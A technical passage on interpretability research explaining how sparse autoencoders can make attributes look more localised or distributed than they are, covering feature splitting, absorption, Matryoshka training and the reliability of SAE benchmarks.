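Confounding can make an attribute look more localised or more distributed than it is. For example, when gender correlates with occupation in the data, gender will look too localised if the embedding encodes it faintly across hundreds of dimensions and occupation in one. It will look too distributed if gender is encoded in one dimension and occupation across hundreds.

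Matching has drawbacks. The matched sample above keeps only 200 of the 1,000 biographies, and with so few, the best of 768 uninformative dimensions would score about 0.61 by chance. Matching also corrects only for properties that researchers have recorded. Some properties are too closely tied to the attribute to match on. In biographies, pronouns reveal gender almost perfectly, so matching on them would leave hardly any women and men to compare.

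### Learning a basis in which attributes are localised

Since the apparent spread of an attribute depends on the axes, researchers can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers *z*, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds *x* by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value. A standard version minimises

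‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using latents. Other versions fix the number of active latents instead. The result is not a rotation, because there are more latents than dimensions and their directions overlap. The hope is that an attribute spread over hundreds of stored dimensions will have a single latent that is active exactly when the attribute is present.

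Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this with the first letters of words, an attribute whose correct value is always known. They used the language model Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have roughly 16,000 or 65,000 latents per layer. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations, then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE's latents matched the probes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

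One reason single-dimension tests misread encodings is feature splitting, where two latents share what one direction in the activations can identify. This makes an attribute look more distributed than it is. In one sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, the letter L had one latent for words starting with "l" and another for words starting with "L". Chanin and colleagues detected such cases with *k*-sparse probes, counting a split whenever adding one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting is fairly harmless, because both latents are easy to find and interpret.

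SAEs can also merge attributes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". With four colours and four shapes, sixteen such latents would let the SAE represent any object with one active latent rather than two. Identifying "red" would then take four latents, so colour would again look more distributed than it is.

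### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. One SAE in the first-letter experiments had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most S-words but not on "short", which activated a latent for that word instead.

The "short" latent carried some of the "starts with S" information in place of the main latent. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but on "short" it was about five times as active as the main latent was on other words. It therefore added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it.

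The training objective rewards this arrangement. Suppose 20% of inputs are S-words other than "short", and 5% are "short". With separate latents for the letter and the word, "short" activates both. If the "short" latent's direction also includes "starts with S", the letter latent can stay at zero and the reconstruction is still perfect. Chanin and colleagues prove that the average sum of activations is

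*p*₁(2 − δ) + *p*₀

where *p*₁ is the share of inputs with both features, *p*₀ the share with only the general one, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Here full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The letter latent's precision stays at 100%, but its recall falls to 0.20/0.25, or 80%. When the researchers trained a small SAE on artificial features with these frequencies, it learned the absorbed solution. When the features occurred independently, it recovered each one correctly.

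Absorption makes an attribute look more localised than it is. One latent appears to detect the whole attribute, but many specialised latents detect the cases it misses. A *k*-sparse probe can overlook these latents. If the main latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.70, its F1 is 0.82. Adding a latent for a word that makes up 1% of the cases raises F1 by only 0.007, so the curve of F1 against *k* looks flat even though full recall would take 30 such latents.

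Researchers often interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. This can reveal false alarms, but not misses, where the latent should have activated and didn't. For monitoring, these misses are worse than random errors because the latent fails on the same inputs every time.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a case as absorption if another latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than any other latent did. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is still weakly active.

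General features can also replace specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse inputs in which *k* related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. Giving each its own latent costs *k*λ. Using one "fruit" latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²*k*, where α is the size of what is specific to each fruit. The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

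With three fruits and α² = 0.5, that happens above λ = 0.75. "Apple" would then look absent from the SAE, even if a probe on the original activations could still detect it. With only one active concept, the shared latent never gives a lower loss, so this mechanism can't explain why the S latent didn't activate on "short".

Zhang and colleagues compared the formula with SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m. The predicted ordering held for word families they had not used to develop the test, with correlations of magnitude 0.61 and 0.91 at two layers. But adding the "parent" direction to the model's activations had the same typical effect as adding a "child" direction, so the experiment doesn't show that a single parent latent had taken over.

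### Remedies and their limits

Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by applying Matryoshka training to SAEs. They trained nested sets of latents, each of which had to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. The first set had 2,048 latents, the second had 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If the latent for "starts with S" is in the first set and the one for "short" is not, the letter latent has to be active on "short" too, because the first set can't use the "short" latent. The table compares the result with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents. Both SAEs had 40 active latents on average.

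| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs, so the latent that represents an attribute in one run may have no counterpart in another.

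Another remedy is to change the training text to disrupt the feature co-occurrence that absorption depends on. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that this reduced absorption in both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

A low absorption rate does not rule out a weaker form of the problem. In one of Chanin and colleagues' small experiments, the general latent had a value of 1.00 when its feature appeared alone but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. A test that counts any value above zero as active would find nothing wrong, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the feature. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this soft absorption and detect it by checking whether the general latent's value rises with those of its specific latents. They found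 that both full and soft absorption damage the concept hierarchies of current SAEs trained on images.

Lenient thresholds can also hide misses. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 is above 0.4, so a latent with perfect precision would pass with a recall of just over 25%.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including a revised absorption score that covers partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and on several tests of whether latents separate attributes. One of these tests addresses confounding by training a probe on data in which profession and gender coincide, removing the latents most associated with gender, and checking whether the probe gets better at identifying profession.

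That test is unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at the test's standard setting, scores for two of four SAEs fell during training. When many latents were removed, scores correlated negatively with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data. A related test, which checks whether removing one class's latents leaves other classes unaffected, was also unreliable. Results from these two tests are therefore weak evidence that Matryoshka SAEs localise attributes better.

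The most reliable measure was a version of *k*-sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the scores by only about 0.2%, though it still did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, but small measurement errors would not explain the gap between 0.05 and 0.49.

Artificial data also allow a more basic test, because researchers know exactly which attributes are present. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, each with a single direction, and arranged many of the features in hierarchies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. The best SAEs, again Matryoshka SAEs, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most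 frequent features.

The comparison favours the probes because they had labels and the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. But SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision, as in the first-letter experiments. The type of SAE that reconstructed the activations best was still poor at detecting the features. An attribute can therefore lie along exactly one direction in a model's activations without any latent detecting it reliably.
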